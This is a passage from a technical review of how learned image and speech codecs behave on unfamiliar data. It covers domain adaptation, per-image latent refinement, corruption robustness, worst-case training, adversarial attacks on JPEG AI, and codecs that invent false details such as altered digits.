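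| ELIC | 1.74% | −23.4% | −25.0% | −13.8% | −13.8% | −12.3% | −17.6% |
| TCM | 1.95% | −27.8% | −13.8% | −9.0% | −14.9% | −10.7% | −15.2% |
| MLIC++ | 0.63% | −14.6% | −12.1% | −8.5% | −9.7% | −10.3% | −11.0% |

*Change in bit rate at equal quality after adaptation with 25 images, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Retraining every parameter on the same images saved between 10.9% and 25.1% on average, hardly more than the adapters did. With only five images, full retraining made Cheng2020 4.4% less efficient on lunar craters, while the adapters made it 8.6% more efficient.

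After adapting ELIC to pixel art, Zhang and colleagues found that energy and entropy had fallen mainly in the low-energy channels and were almost unchanged in the high-energy ones. Their explanation predicts this, but the result isn't decisive. Training that rewards small files has to remove bits from somewhere, and the channels that had unexpectedly filled up were an obvious place.

The average saving for ELIC fell from 17.6% to 10.6% with adapters that filter each channel separately and cannot move information between channels. Adapters that both mixed channels and filtered neighbouring positions saved 17.4%, with about six times as many parameters to send. So mixing channels seems to matter, and extra capacity on its own does not help.

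The entropy model appears to matter less. Adapters in the encoder and decoder alone saved 15.4%, and adding adapters to the entropy model raised the saving only to 16.4%. A final round of training on the last part of the decoder brought it to 17.6%. This comparison does not isolate the entropy model's effect, because the encoder's adapters can learn to produce latents that suit the old probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a run with entropy-model adapters alone. But the result agrees with the calculation above, in which better probabilities recovered less than half of the extra bits.

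After adaptation, the codecs roughly matched H.266 on everything except pixel art, where they still fell short despite some of the largest savings in the table. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the domain gap. The adapters are probably not too small, since full retraining did little better on pixel art and, for MLIC++, slightly worse. Twenty-five images may be too few, or the architecture may suit smooth pictures better than blocks of flat colour. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

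The receiver also needs the decoder's adapters, which are sent once per domain. For ELIC these have 0.71 million parameters, or about 1.4 megabytes at 16 bits each. An image of 600 × 800 pixels at 0.3 bits per pixel takes 18 kilobytes, so a 17.6% saving is about 3.2 kilobytes, and it would take roughly 450 images to offset the size of the adapters. Sending adapters therefore suits a lunar orbiter or a hospital's slide archive, but not someone sending a single screenshot. It also requires somebody to know in advance which domain the images will come from and to have examples from it.

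### Fitting the codec to one image

The sender has the original image, so it can instead adapt to each image as it arrives, without other examples. In the simplest method, the sender encodes the image as usual, then adjusts the latents by gradient descent to lower R + λD for that image, without changing the networks. It sends these latents in an ordinary file, which any copy of the decoder can read.

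Tsubota and colleagues refined the latents for up to 2,000 steps, then trained 768 adapter parameters in the decoder for up to 500 more. They sent those parameters along with the image. They measured the contribution of each stage using H.266 as the baseline.

| WACNN | Photographs | Comics | Line drawings | Vector art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | −6.3% | +11.6% | +14.5% | +25.3% |
| With refined latents | −9.8% | −0.5% | +1.8% | +8.5% |
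| With refined latents and adapters | −9.8% | −2.8% | −0.3% | +2.9% |

*BD-rate against H.266, from Tsubota and colleagues.*

Refining the latents produced most of the gain, and it helped on photographs too. An encoder that makes one pass over each image rarely finds the best latents for it, which researchers call the amortization gap. Part of the gain on comics is therefore unrelated to distribution shift. The adapters made no difference on photographs and helped most on vector art, which suggests that the decoder fits unfamiliar images badly and that better latents cannot fully compensate.

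Sending parameters with every image quickly increases file size. Under the probability model that Tsubota and colleagues chose, even an adapter parameter of zero takes about 1.8 bits, so the adapters add at least 1,400 bits to each file. For their average piece of vector art, that is about 0.004 bits per pixel, or 4% of a file at 0.1 bits per pixel. In the same tests, an older method that updated 9,283 decoder parameters for each image needed more than three times as many bits as H.266 on average. Another, which updated the whole decoder and entropy model, needed almost five times as many.

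Tsubota and colleagues' method increased the time to encode an image from 0.16 seconds to 260 seconds on a Tesla V100 graphics processor, but barely slowed decoding. Zhang and colleagues adapted Cheng2020 to a whole domain in less than half an hour on the same type of processor, about as long as Tsubota and colleagues' method would need for seven images. They also found that refining each image after domain adaptation gave a further gain.

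Chen and colleagues returned to the latents alone and asked why a method that works well on photographs loses its advantage on other images. With Cheng2020, refining both the latents *y* and the summary *z* saved 12.7% on photographs, while refining *y* alone saved 6.8%. On three of five unfamiliar collections, including two of screenshots, refining both did worse than refining *y* alone. It improved quality but used too many bits.

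The difficulty is that the summary must meet two requirements that can conflict on unfamiliar images. It must take few bits to encode under probabilities learned from photographs, and it must accurately predict the spread of the latents. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the number of bits used for the summary fell early in the search, then rose again while the number used for the latents was still falling.

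Their remedy penalises summaries that are improbable given the current latents. They estimate that probability by running the hyperprior's encoder 20 times with random parts switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary. The penalty raised the average saving across the five unfamiliar collections from about 21% to 27%. The method also saved 16% on photographs, so much of its benefit again comes from correcting ordinary encoder imprecision. The penalised term is less than 0.001 bits per pixel in their plots, which suggests that it helps by guiding the search rather than through the bits it represents.

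This approach sends no extra parameters and works even when the decoder is fixed in hardware. The full 2,000 steps took about 60 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, while one step took less than a tenth of a second. In a timing test on screenshots, the first 500 steps took 15 seconds and achieved about 70% of the final saving. Chen and colleagues also added Tsubota and colleagues' adapters to WACNN after refining its latents. This raised the saving from 14% to 23% on one set of screenshots but left it at 5.5% on photographs. Both papers found that changing the decoder helps on unfamiliar images but not on familiar ones.

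### What newer codecs change

Learned codecs have improved a great deal on standard benchmarks since these experiments. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) compiles BD-rates for 15 of them against a common reference. The 2018 hyperprior codec needed 30% more bits than the reference, Cheng2020 4.6% more and MLIC++ 11.8% fewer. Two recent codecs, HPCM and DHIC, needed 19% to 20% fewer.

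The four codecs that Zhang and colleagues adapted are in the same order in that compilation as in their own table, and the strongest codec gained least from adaptation. This may be because better codecs lose less on unfamiliar images. But four codecs are a small sample, and a small gain could also mean that a codec is harder to adapt. The compilation gives only one figure per codec, so it can't show whether HPCM and DHIC keep their advantage on screenshots.

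There is also no common test for unfamiliar domains. Lieberman and colleagues built a shared benchmark for corrupted photographs, but the teams of Zhang, Tsubota and Chen each assembled a different mixture of artwork, screenshots and scientific images. Researchers often test new codecs only on photographs. For example, *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) compares its codec with JPEG AI and many others on the 428 images of the CLIC 2020 test set, which Zhang and colleagues classify as a natural-image benchmark.

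Recent papers nonetheless treat the problem as unsolved. *Neural Video Compression with Domain Transfer* (2026) reports that screen recordings, animations and medical videos still reduce the efficiency of learned video codecs. Its remedy, similar to latent refinement, is to have the sender adjust the latents for each video while leaving the decoder unchanged. *Generative Latent Coding for Ultra-Low Bitrate Image Compression* (2025) acknowledges that its codec performs very well on several benchmarks but cannot guarantee clear and accurate screen content.

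Much recent work aims to make adaptation faster. In lossless compression, *Rethinking Autoregressive Models for Lossless Image Compression* (2025) reports adapting to an image in 8.4 seconds, about 700 times faster than an earlier method. In *Spatial Competition for Low-Complexity Learned Image Compression* (2026), the sender has several specialised codecs and picks the one with the best trade-off between bits and distortion for each part of the picture. This is much quicker than adapting by gradient descent, but it can only help with an unfamiliar image if one of the codecs happens to suit it.

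Other codecs are fitted to a single image. The sender trains a very small network on the image and transmits the network itself, so there is no training set for the image to differ from. *LC3EM* improves the entropy model of one such codec, saving 2.4% to 2.9% on two collections of screenshots but only 1.1% on Kodak's photographs. These codecs again need a long optimisation for every image.

### Speech at a fixed bit rate

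Many learned audio codecs cannot use extra bits for an unfamiliar recording. They encode each short stretch of sound by choosing one vector from each of several numbered lists, called codebooks. Each choice after the first encodes the error left by the earlier ones. With 16 codebooks of 1,024 entries, each choice takes 10 bits, so at 150 stretches per second the bit rate is 16 × 10 × 150 = 24,000 bits per second. Because this rate is the same for any sound, a mismatch between the recording and the training data can only reduce the quality.

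In *ComplexDec*, Wu, Marković and colleagues (2025) measured how far quality falls on unfamiliar speech. They trained three codecs on about 30 hours of people reading aloud and tested them on expressive speech from other speakers, recorded with different equipment. For comparison, they also trained the same codecs on both kinds of speech and repeated the test. Twelve listeners rated the results from 1 to 5. The natural recordings scored 4.18.

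For AudioDec, which compresses the sound wave directly, the score fell from 3.06 with both kinds of training to 1.49 with read speech alone. For ScoreDec, which adds a second network to clean up the output, it fell from 4.28 to 2.46. ComplexDec, the paper's own codec, scored 3.93 with both kinds of training and 3.99 with read speech alone.

The errors suggest that AudioDec has trouble with the harmonics of loud speech, the regularly spaced frequencies that vibrating vocal cords produce. It kept the overall shape of the sound but blurred them, and the voice came out hoarse. ScoreDec's cleaning network could not restore the harmonics. Whispering has no harmonics, and AudioDec scored 3.58 on a whisper, better than after training on both kinds of speech. The listeners heard only one loud clip and one whispered clip, so these two results are more useful as illustrations than as measurements.

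Wu and colleagues blame the information that the encoder discards before quantization. AudioDec reduces each stretch of 320 samples to 64 numbers. ComplexDec converts the sound to a spectrum and keeps 256 numbers, at the same final bit rate. Similarly, autoencoders with larger latents usually reconstructed unfamiliar inputs better.

More training data alone did not solve the problem. Encodec, a public codec trained on a large and varied collection, scored 2.39 and 2.65 in its two versions. DAC, another public codec with a much wider latent, scored 3.70, but it was also trained on a great deal of data. ComplexDec differs from AudioDec in its input and training objective as well as its width. The experiment therefore gives good reason to keep more information, but it doesn't isolate the effect of doing so. ComplexDec's cleaning network also makes it slower than real time on a high-end processor,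 so it cannot yet handle live calls.

Cerovaz, Mancusi and Rodolà (2026) tested a milder shift in *EuleroDec*. They trained their codec and a rival, APCodec, on clean audiobook recordings, then tested both on recordings with background noise, echoes and different microphones. At about 6,000 bits per second, APCodec's signal-to-error ratio fell from 7.9 decibels on clean recordings to 0.35 on the others, while EuleroDec's fell from 10.5 to 7.6. At twice the bit rate, APCodec's ratio fell only from 5.9 to 5.6. Encodec's ratio fell less than EuleroDec's at the lower rate, from 7.5 to 5.6, but Encodec had been trained on the full audiobook collection, so the difficult recordings were probably closer to its training data.

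## Noise, blur and other corruptions in image codecs

Lieberman and colleagues compared each reconstruction of a corrupted photograph with both the corrupted input and the clean original. They also broke each error down by spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness changes across the picture. Broad shading has a low frequency, while grain and sharp edges contain high frequencies.

Write X for the clean photograph, c(X) for the corrupted version, and C(·) for the result of compressing and decompressing an image. PSD(·) gives the strength of an image at each frequency, taken from its Fourier transform. The three measures, each averaged over a set of photographs, are

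D = PSD(X − C(X)), G = PSD(c(X) − C(c(X))), R = PSD(X − C(c(X))).

D is the error on clean photographs. G is the error against the corrupted input, so a low G means the codec preserved the corruption along with the rest of the image. R is the error against the original, uncorrupted photograph, so a low R means the codec removed the corruption.

The researchers used the same transform to sort their 15 corruptions by the frequencies they disturb most. According to LLNL, the US laboratory where two of the researchers work, weather effects, brightness and contrast count as low-frequency, blurring and pixelation as medium, and noise as high. The main comparison covered two conventional codecs, JPEG and JPEG2000, and two learned ones, the 2018 hyperprior codec and ELIC. Both learned codecs were trained only on photographs from the CLIC collection.

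### Snow, blur and noise

On clean photographs, the four codecs reached PSNRs of about 28 to 42 dB, depending on the bit rate. With snow added, the range was about 22 to 40 dB across the severities. Lieberman and colleagues describe this as almost as good as on clean images, which is fair at the top of the range but too favorable at the bottom, where PSNR was about 6 dB lower. The codecs reconstructed photographs with glass blur better than clean ones.

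Shot noise, the grain of a picture taken in too little light, gave very different results. At the mildest of the five severities, the PSNR against the noisy input was only in the low 20s. At the worst, none of the four codecs got above 14 dB, which means a typical error of about 51 brightness levels out of 255. The score depended mainly on the amount of noise, and raising the bit rate or changing the codec made little difference. This would happen if the codecs were removing most of the noise, because even a perfect copy of the clean photograph would differ from the noisy input by all of the noise.

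The 14 dB limit does not apply to the H.266 software VTM, which preserved shot noise much more accurately in the paper's appendix by making much larger files. At one setting it used 2.32 bits per pixel on clean photographs and 16.49 on those with the worst shot noise. An uncompressed colour image takes 24, so VTM saved less than a third. Someone who had planned storage around the clean photographs would need about seven times as much for the noisiest ones. The learned codecs also used more bits than JPEG2000 on noisy images, but with no gain in accuracy.

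### Why learned codecs drop fine detail

Lieberman and colleagues explain the loss with a linear autoencoder. For photographs, the principal components that such a network keeps or drops are roughly the Fourier patterns themselves. A pattern with *i* waves across the picture and *j* down it has a variance of roughly 1/(i² + j²), so a network trained on photographs keeps the low frequencies and drops the high ones. If the latent has *r* numbers and the image has *K* colour channels, the network keeps the patterns for which

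i² + j² ≤ r/(πK).

The limit comes from counting patterns, since a disc of radius ρ in frequency space contains about πρ² of them in each channel. For a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, a latent one sixteenth as large has 12,288 numbers, so the network keeps patterns of up to about 36 waves across the picture, although the pixels could represent 128.

Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so this network discards 15/16 of that energy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 51 brightness levels, the PSNR is 14.3 dB against the noisy input and 26 dB against the clean photograph, ignoring detail lost from the photograph itself. The 14.3 dB figure is close to the ceiling that the researchers measured with real codecs.

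The same explanation applies to the other corruptions. Snow consists mostly of low frequencies, which the network keeps, so it survives compression. Blur removes high frequencies that the network would have dropped anyway, so compression discards less from a blurred image.

The linear network has no bit rate, and Lieberman and colleagues expect it to describe real codecs only when files are large. It fits the hyperprior codec best. On clean photographs, that codec lost the highest frequencies first and then lower ones as the bit rate fell, whereas ELIC's errors were spread fairly evenly across frequencies. With heavy shot noise, both learned codecs distorted the highest frequencies most. JPEG also discards fine detail, but the user can change the table that controls this.

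Newer codecs suggest that learning from photographs does not have to cause this loss. Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Image Compression with DCT-Based Spectral Diagnostics*, fed codecs synthetic images built from wave patterns of known frequency. They measured the gain *g*, the fraction of a pattern's amplitude that came back at the right frequency. For a pattern with one unit of energy, the squared error is

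(1 − g)² + E,

where E is the energy that the codec put at other frequencies. At roughly 1 bit per pixel, six older learned codecs had average gains of 0.02 to 0.23 in the highest quarter of the frequencies. The newer TCM and FTIC had gains of 0.78 and 0.97.

These gains do not predict errors on photographs. When Kalmykov and colleagues tried to predict those errors from the measured responses, they overestimated the learned codecs' squared errors by factors of 1.7 to 44. A codec quantises a pattern differently on its own than within a picture. Kalmykov and colleagues also did not test noisy photographs, so we don't know whether FTIC would preserve shot noise.

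### Who wants the noise

Photographers usually want noise removed, but an astronomer who plans to average a hundred exposures needs the codec to preserve it. Averaging that many cuts random noise to a tenth and can reveal objects too faint to see in any single exposure. But it can't recover an object that the codec smoothed away in every exposure along with the noise.

No codec can satisfy both users, for a simple geometric reason. Going from the clean photograph to the reconstruction and then to the corrupted input cannot be shorter than going directly, so at every frequency

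R + G ≥ PSD(X − c(X)).

The same holds for root-mean-square pixel error. If the noise amounts to 51 brightness levels, the error against the noisy input and the error against the clean photograph must add up to at least 51. At least one of them is therefore 25.5 or more, which limits the corresponding PSNR to 20 dB. Reporting only one PSNR favors either users who want the noise preserved or users who want it removed.

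On images with shot noise, the learned codecs produced output closer to the clean photograph than JPEG or JPEG2000 did. None of the four codecs removed snow or glass blur. To check whether the difference matters in practice, the researchers gave the decompressed images to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and compared the codecs at settings that gave equal PSNR on clean images.

| Corruption (severity 3) | Uncompressed | ELIC, 36.9 dB | JPEG, 36.9 dB | ELIC, 33.0 dB | JPEG, 33.0 dB |
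|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 72% | 74% | 64% | 70% |
| Snow | 34% | 31% | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| Fog | 46% | 28% | 44% | 11% | 28% |
| Reduced contrast | 44% | 26% | 42% | 9% | 27% |
| Glass blur | 16% | 19% | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| Shot noise | 29% | 32% | 28% | 27% | 35% |

*Share of images classified correctly, from Lieberman and colleagues.*

At the higher quality, compressing noisy images with ELIC made them slightly easier to classify than leaving them uncompressed. At the lower quality, JPEG had this effect and ELIC did not, so learned codecs are not always better denoisers for classification. Denoising can also improve as a codec gets worse at reproducing images. Deleting 95% of one learned codec's weights made its reproductions less accurate but raised classification accuracy on images with shot noise from 29% to 32% at 0.77 bits per pixel.

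The results for fog are more worrying. ELIC at the lower quality cut accuracy from 46% to 11%, even though these codecs supposedly handle low-frequency corruptions such as fog well. This is probably because fog makes the detail in a scene faint. Erasing faint detail saves bits and adds little to the mean squared error, so a codec trained on that error will tend to erase it.

A comparison of codecs on foggy images supports this explanation. At 0.24 bits per pixel, the classifier recognised 8% of the images compressed by the hyperprior codec trained on mean squared error, and 18% of those compressed by the same design trained on MS-SSIM, which accounts for contrast. It recognised 21% of those compressed by JPEG2000.

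### Whether JPEG avoids abrupt failures

Lei and colleagues write that JPEG degrades less abruptly than learned compressors and performs more consistently on natural images, but they give this as background and report no experiment with JPEG. They trained their own compressor only on MNIST's handwritten digits. It encodes each image as ten latent values with 12 possible levels each, or 10 × log₂ 12 = 35.85 bits. A code that small has little room for anything except digits, and its length is fixed, so the compressor cannot use more bits on a difficult image as a photographic codec can. Their measure, squared error against the altered input, corresponds to G. They do not examine whether the compressor recovered the clean digit.

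Lieberman and colleagues tested JPEG on photographs, and the claim fails for shot noise. JPEG preserved the noise no better than the learned codecs did, and even mild noise lowered its PSNR to the low 20s. The claim is much better supported for fog and reduced contrast, where JPEG kept far more of the information needed for classification.

Kalmykov and colleagues found an abrupt failure in released versions of the learned codec Cheng2020. One version reproduced a pattern of fine stripes with a squared error of 0.002, relative to an input energy of 1. For the next pattern in the series, with very slightly finer stripes, the error was 19,000 before the software clipped the pixels to valid values, and a coloured blotch remained after clipping. JPEG's inverse transform cannot amplify an input in this way.

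But the fault may be specific to those weights. A closely related version of Cheng2020 had a median error of 0.05 on a similar series of patterns, compared with 0.65 for the faulty version after clipping. Kalmykov and colleagues also retrained the faulty decoder on both photographs and wave patterns. On one test photograph, the retrained decoder removed a coloured artefact and raised the PSNR from 26.9 to 31.2 dB from the same compressed file.

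JPEG has an advantage over learned codecs with faint detail and with sudden, gross errors, but not with noise at ordinary file sizes. The digit experiments show how badly a compressor with narrow training and a tiny fixed budget can fail, but they provide little evidence about photographic codecs.

### Training for the worst case

Adaptation after training needs examples from the new domain or extra time for each image. Lei and colleagues instead prepare the compressor for shifts in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average distortion under the training distribution P₀. They minimise the largest average distortion under any distribution P near P₀:

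min over f, g of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[d(X, g(f(X)))].

W is the Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average squared change in pixels that turns one distribution of images into the other. The distributions within a distance ρ form a Wasserstein ball, which includes those produced by small amounts of blur, noise and movement. Because ρ limits the average squared change, most images in the worst distribution may be unaltered while a few are altered severely.

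Nobody can search through all these distributions directly, but a known result turns the problem into a search around each training image. For an image *x*, the algorithm looks for the altered image *x′* that maximises

d(x′, g(f(x′))) − γ‖x′ − x‖².

The training method changes the pixels in several steps of gradient ascent, then updates the networks to reconstruct the altered image better. The weight γ sets the penalty for altering an image, and a lower penalty corresponds to a larger ball.

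On digits, the training reduced worst-case distortion under large shifts to far below that of the standard compressor. Under small shifts, every robust compressor did worse than the standard one, and those trained for larger shifts lost more performance on ordinary digits. Adding random noise of the same average size to the training images also helped, but less, because random noise is seldom the most damaging change.

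Lei and colleagues also tried a two-stage code to ease this conflict. One encoder produces all ten latent values. A first decoder uses only some of them and is trained on ordinary digits, while a second uses all ten and is trained on the worst-case images. Each training batch uses one of the two decoders, chosen at random. With the larger ball, giving 25 of the 36 bits to the first stage made the second decoder more robust than a single-stage compressor at every shift they tested. With the smaller ball, the split made little difference. They suggest, but do not establish, that the structure helps training find a better solution.

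The most successful design was built for one known shift, rotation. The compressor estimates the angle of a digit, turns it upright, and uses about 7 bits for the angle and 29 for the upright digit. This gave much lower distortion at all angles than worst-case training did. The same network showed no such gain when it did not send the angle, so the benefit came from sending it.

Training on a mixture of upright and rotated digits worked about as well as worst-case training on the rotated ones, and it kept distortion on upright digits very low. A compressor can therefore be made robust with little added distortion on familiar images when the designer knows what shift to expect.

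### A price that training cannot remove

More data or a better network would not always eliminate the trade-off. Suppose a compressor must store a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, using one of four codes. The best design divides the range into four cells of width 0.25 and returns the middle of the cell, for a mean squared error of 1/(12 × 4²) = 0.0052. If the numbers are instead drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1.2, everything above 0.75 is returned as 0.875, and the error rises to 0.0133. Cells of width 0.3 reduce the larger of the two errors to 0.0078, but that is now the error on the original range, 50% more than before.

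Lei and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. With N codes and a range that may grow by any amount less than 1/N, the design with the smallest worst-case error is always strictly worse on the original range than the design made for that range. The proof shows that only one design is best for the original range and that another design has a smaller worst-case error. The theorem covers single numbers and a fixed set of codes, and it gives no estimate of the loss for photographs.

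A compressor that can lengthen its files can use more bits instead of losing accuracy. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Shannon Limits using the Wasserstein Distance* (2024) studies the bit rate needed for the worst source in a Wasserstein ball around the ordinary data. Malik, Kargin and colleagues prove that if the ordinary data follow a bell curve, so does the worst source. For a single value with standard deviation σ, and a ball that allows a root-mean-square change of *r*, the worst source has a standard deviation of σ + *r*. Keeping the same accuracy then takes log₂(1 + *r*/σ) extra bits per value, which is one bit when *r* equals σ. This is a theoretical limit for very long sequences, and practical codecs would need more.

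### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, calculated to do as much damage as possible. The resulting images resemble the altered images in worst-case training, except that the attacker must keep the change to each image within a limit and doesn't need the result to look like anything a camera would produce. Attacks are therefore a poor guide to how often a codec will fail by accident, but they show how much damage a small change can do.

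Kovalev, Bychkov and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring adversarial robustness of JPEG AI*, attacked three development versions of the new JPEG AI standard and a range of other learned codecs. JPEG AI was relatively robust, and version 6.1 improved on 5.1, but attacks still degraded its output. They also made files larger, even when they targeted only image quality.

Bychkov, Abud and colleagues (2025), in *NIC-RobustBench*, tested the later version 7.1 of JPEG AI and ranked it nearer the middle. The results differ partly because of the measure used. Kovalev and colleagues compared how faithfully a codec reproduces an attacked image and a clean one. By that measure, JPEG AI's high-complexity mode ranked third of 13 codecs in the newer test under an attack on reconstruction. Bychkov and colleagues also measured how much a codec amplifies the attacker's change, and by that measure the mode ranked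 sixth. CDC, which decodes with a diffusion model, was the most vulnerable by both measures.

Across the benchmark, larger codecs tended to be easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between size and damage. Versions designed for low bit rates resisted attacks best, which Bychkov and colleagues attribute partly to their loss of high frequencies. The same filtering that prevents a codec from reproducing noise faithfully also removes some attacks. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (2025) proposes learned compression as protection for image classifiers for this reason. It also cites work on JPEG in which attackers who accounted for the compression step recovered most of the attack's effect.

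The researchers needed full access to a codec to calculate the successful attacks, but not always to the codec they damaged. In both studies, images altered to attack one codec could also harm others, especially the same design at another bit rate. Kovalev and colleagues found that attacks also carried over between versions of JPEG AI. Attacks based only on submitting images to a codec and examining the results did almost nothing, even with 10,000 attempts per image. Mirroring an image before compression and mirroring it back afterwards reduced the damage in both studies. Neither study included attacks on conventional JPEG, so the results don't show whether it is safer. Bychkov and colleagues point out that JPEG AI sometimes produces similar severe artefacts on unaltered natural photographs.

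## Reconstructions that look right but are wrong

Learned codecs can return a sharp, clean picture with a false detail in it, and unlike a severe artefact, the false detail gives the viewer no sign that something has gone wrong. Hofer and Böhme, in *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, show a photograph with a row of digits, 2264–7668. After compression to 0.46 bits per pixel with HiFiC, a learned codec designed for realistic output, the row read 2254–7664. The digits were clearly legible, and text-recognition software also read them as 2254–7664. In a JPEG file of the same size, the digits were hard to read, so few people would have relied on them.

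### Why a realistic decoder has to guess

Suppose the bits in a compressed file fit a 6 and an 8 equally well, and the two digits differ only in a few pixels, which are −1 (dark) in one and +1 (light) in the other. A decoder trained on mean squared error minimizes its loss by returning the average, 0. This gives a squared error of 1 at each of those pixels and looks like a grey smudge. A decoder that picks one of the digits has no error half the time and a squared error of 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Picking doubles the average error, but the output looks like a real digit even when it is the wrong one.

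Training a decoder for realism rewards it for filling in plausible detail. HiFiC trains its decoder against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish reconstructions from real photographs. Together they form a generative adversarial network (GAN). Smudges are easy to distinguish from real photographs, so the decoder learns to avoid them. The diffusion decoder in the codec CDC starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the latent. In both codecs, the missing detail comes from patterns that the decoder learned from its training images. The training objective also penalises differences from the original, but giving more weight to perceptual quality leaves the decoder freer to make details up.

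Realism training therefore removes the blur and blocks that make people distrust a bad JPEG, but it does not bring back the lost information.

Compressors without neural networks have made the same kind of mistake. In 2013, David Kriesel found that some office scanners were changing digits in documents, for example from 6 to 8. The scanners' compression stored one copy of characters that looked alike and reused it, but a bug caused it to match characters that were different. Hofer (2026), in *The Role of Lossy Compression in Digital Image Forensics*, contrasts this with miscompressions in learned codecs, which result from how the codecs work rather than from a fixable bug.

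### Counting altered details

Hofer and Böhme call a change to part of a picture a miscompression if a person would describe that part differently after compression. Their examples include brake lights that go out, a cross that disappears from a church tower, and a green arrow on a traffic light that becomes a plain green disc.

To build their dataset, Hofer and Böhme started with 2,491 photographs from three standard benchmarks. They removed 912 that were unlikely to show miscompressions, such as pictures without people, text, vehicles or buildings, and kept 1,563. They used six codecs, four per photograph, at two settings that aimed for about 0.25 and 0.75 bits per pixel. Over ten months, three trained labelers compared 10,828 reconstructions with the originals and marked 18,019 miscompressions. They left out errors that a viewer could suspect from the reconstruction alone, such as obviously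 blurred lettering.

| Codec | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior, trained on mean squared error | 47.4% | 3.2% |
| Hyperprior, trained on MS-SSIM | 53.6% | 15.2% |
| HiFiC | 69.2% | 23.9% |
| STF, trained on mean squared error | 62.8% | 25.7% |
| CDC | 49.4% | 20.1% |
| JPEG AI | 64.5% | 16.5% |

*Share of reconstructions with at least one miscompression, from Hofer and Böhme.*

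Hofer reports miscompressions in about one image in two at the low setting, one in five at the high setting and one in three overall. Weighting each codec by the number of images viewed gives 60%, 18% and 39% respectively. But these rates apply to photographs selected for having details that could go wrong. If none of the excluded photographs would have shown a miscompression, the rates for the full collection would be about 38% at the low setting and 12% at the high one.

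The three labelers often disagreed, giving the same verdict on only 29 of the 50 reconstructions they all checked. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.43 per image (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.62). Only one person labeled each of the other images, so a different team might have reached a noticeably different total. Some disagreement is expected because people differ over whether a changed detail matters, but it makes small differences between codecs meaningless.

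Even the large differences are hard to interpret. At the high setting, the hyperprior codec trained on MS-SSIM had nearly five times the miscompression rate of the one trained on mean squared error. Hofer attributes this to the perceptual training objective, but the two versions compressed different halves of the photographs, and Hofer and Böhme note that a high bit rate may explain the lower miscompression rate. HiFiC's rates look bad partly because its two versions were designed for only 0.14 and 0.45 bits per pixel. STF had the highest miscompression rate at the high setting, although it was trained on mean squared error without a discriminator. A codec can therefore miscompress without being trained for realism, even if such training makes invented detail more convincing.

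Miscompressions occur in many images but typically affect only around 0.1% of the pixels, so they have little effect on measures of average error. If a codec gets 0.1% of the pixels wrong by 50 brightness levels in a picture with an otherwise 30 dB PSNR, the PSNR falls by less than 0.2 dB. A sender who has the original and checks only the PSNR will miss the change.

### What people make of the changes

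In *When the Codec Hallucinates* (Hofer and Böhme, 2026), 115 computer science students compared original images with versions that had supposedly spread on social media. Each student saw twelve pairs. Six contained a miscompression, three used JPEG, two used a learned codec without a miscompression, and one pair was identical. Students who noticed a difference rated, on a six-point scale, whether it could cause misunderstandings and whether it came from deliberate editing or accidental distortion.

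The students rated miscompressions about one point higher than the other images for the risk of misunderstanding, a gap of 0.86 standard deviations (Cohen's *d* = 0.86). They also rated deliberate editing about one point more likely (*d* = 0.78) and accidental distortion 0.7 points less likely (*d* = 0.64). For JPEG images, all three effects were reversed. The students knew what JPEG damage looks like, but only 32% had heard of neural compression.

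Someone who compares a received picture with the original might mistake compression errors for editing and accuse the sender of manipulating it, and software may not settle the dispute. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues found in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2025) that leading forensic detectors performed worse on images compressed with JPEG AI. Hofer also cites two studies in which deepfake detectors tended to classify genuine photographs as fake after neural compression.

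The study measured how people judge a difference once they see it, not how often a receiver without the original would be misled. The researchers also chose the miscompressions by hand, and a different choice of pictures could have made the average effect much larger or smaller. Some of the miscompressions worried almost nobody. For example, when open window shades appeared closed, 64% of the students noticed a difference, but few thought it could cause a misunderstanding.

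Hofer and Böhme recommend telling viewers when an image has been neurally compressed, because nobody can reliably flag individual errors. This seems reasonable, but a warning on every such image doesn't help viewers decide which details, such as digits, to distrust.

### Searching for artefacts in JPEG AI

A sender can look for damage in particular places instead of averaging the error over the whole picture. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts* (Tsereh, Mirgaleev and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that take the original, the JPEG AI reconstruction and a version compressed with a conventional codec at a similar bit rate. Each detector measures the local error of both compressed versions and subtracts one from the other. A large difference marks a place where JPEG AI failed and the conventional codec did not.

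Different kinds of damage need different measures. To find corrupted text, the software locates lettering in the original, then compares the shapes in each area of lettering with those in the reconstruction. To find large colour changes, it uses a formula for how different two colours look to people. Separate detectors check textures and the direction of edges.

The researchers tested each detector on 50 confirmed artefacts of its type and 50 images without that type. The text detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the best general quality measure. For large colour changes the figures were 0.83 and 0.55, and for texture 0.80 and 0.73. The detector for small colour changes reached only 0.63. These figures are probably too favourable, because the same detectors had assembled the collection of artefacts used in the test, which therefore excluded any artefact that all of them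 missed.

That collection came from about 350,000 images and contained 46,440 artefacts, about 60% of them at the lowest of five quality settings. An artefact was confirmed if one of three participants voted for it. *JPEG AI Image Compression Visual Artifacts Dataset*, by Vatolin, Tsereh and colleagues, describes a newer version that requires at least 12 votes out of 15. It has 50,370 artefacts, including 28,294 cases of corrupted text, and adds five other learned codecs. Neither total measures how often miscompressions occur, because smeared textures that change no meaning and text that has become obviously illegible also count as artefacts.

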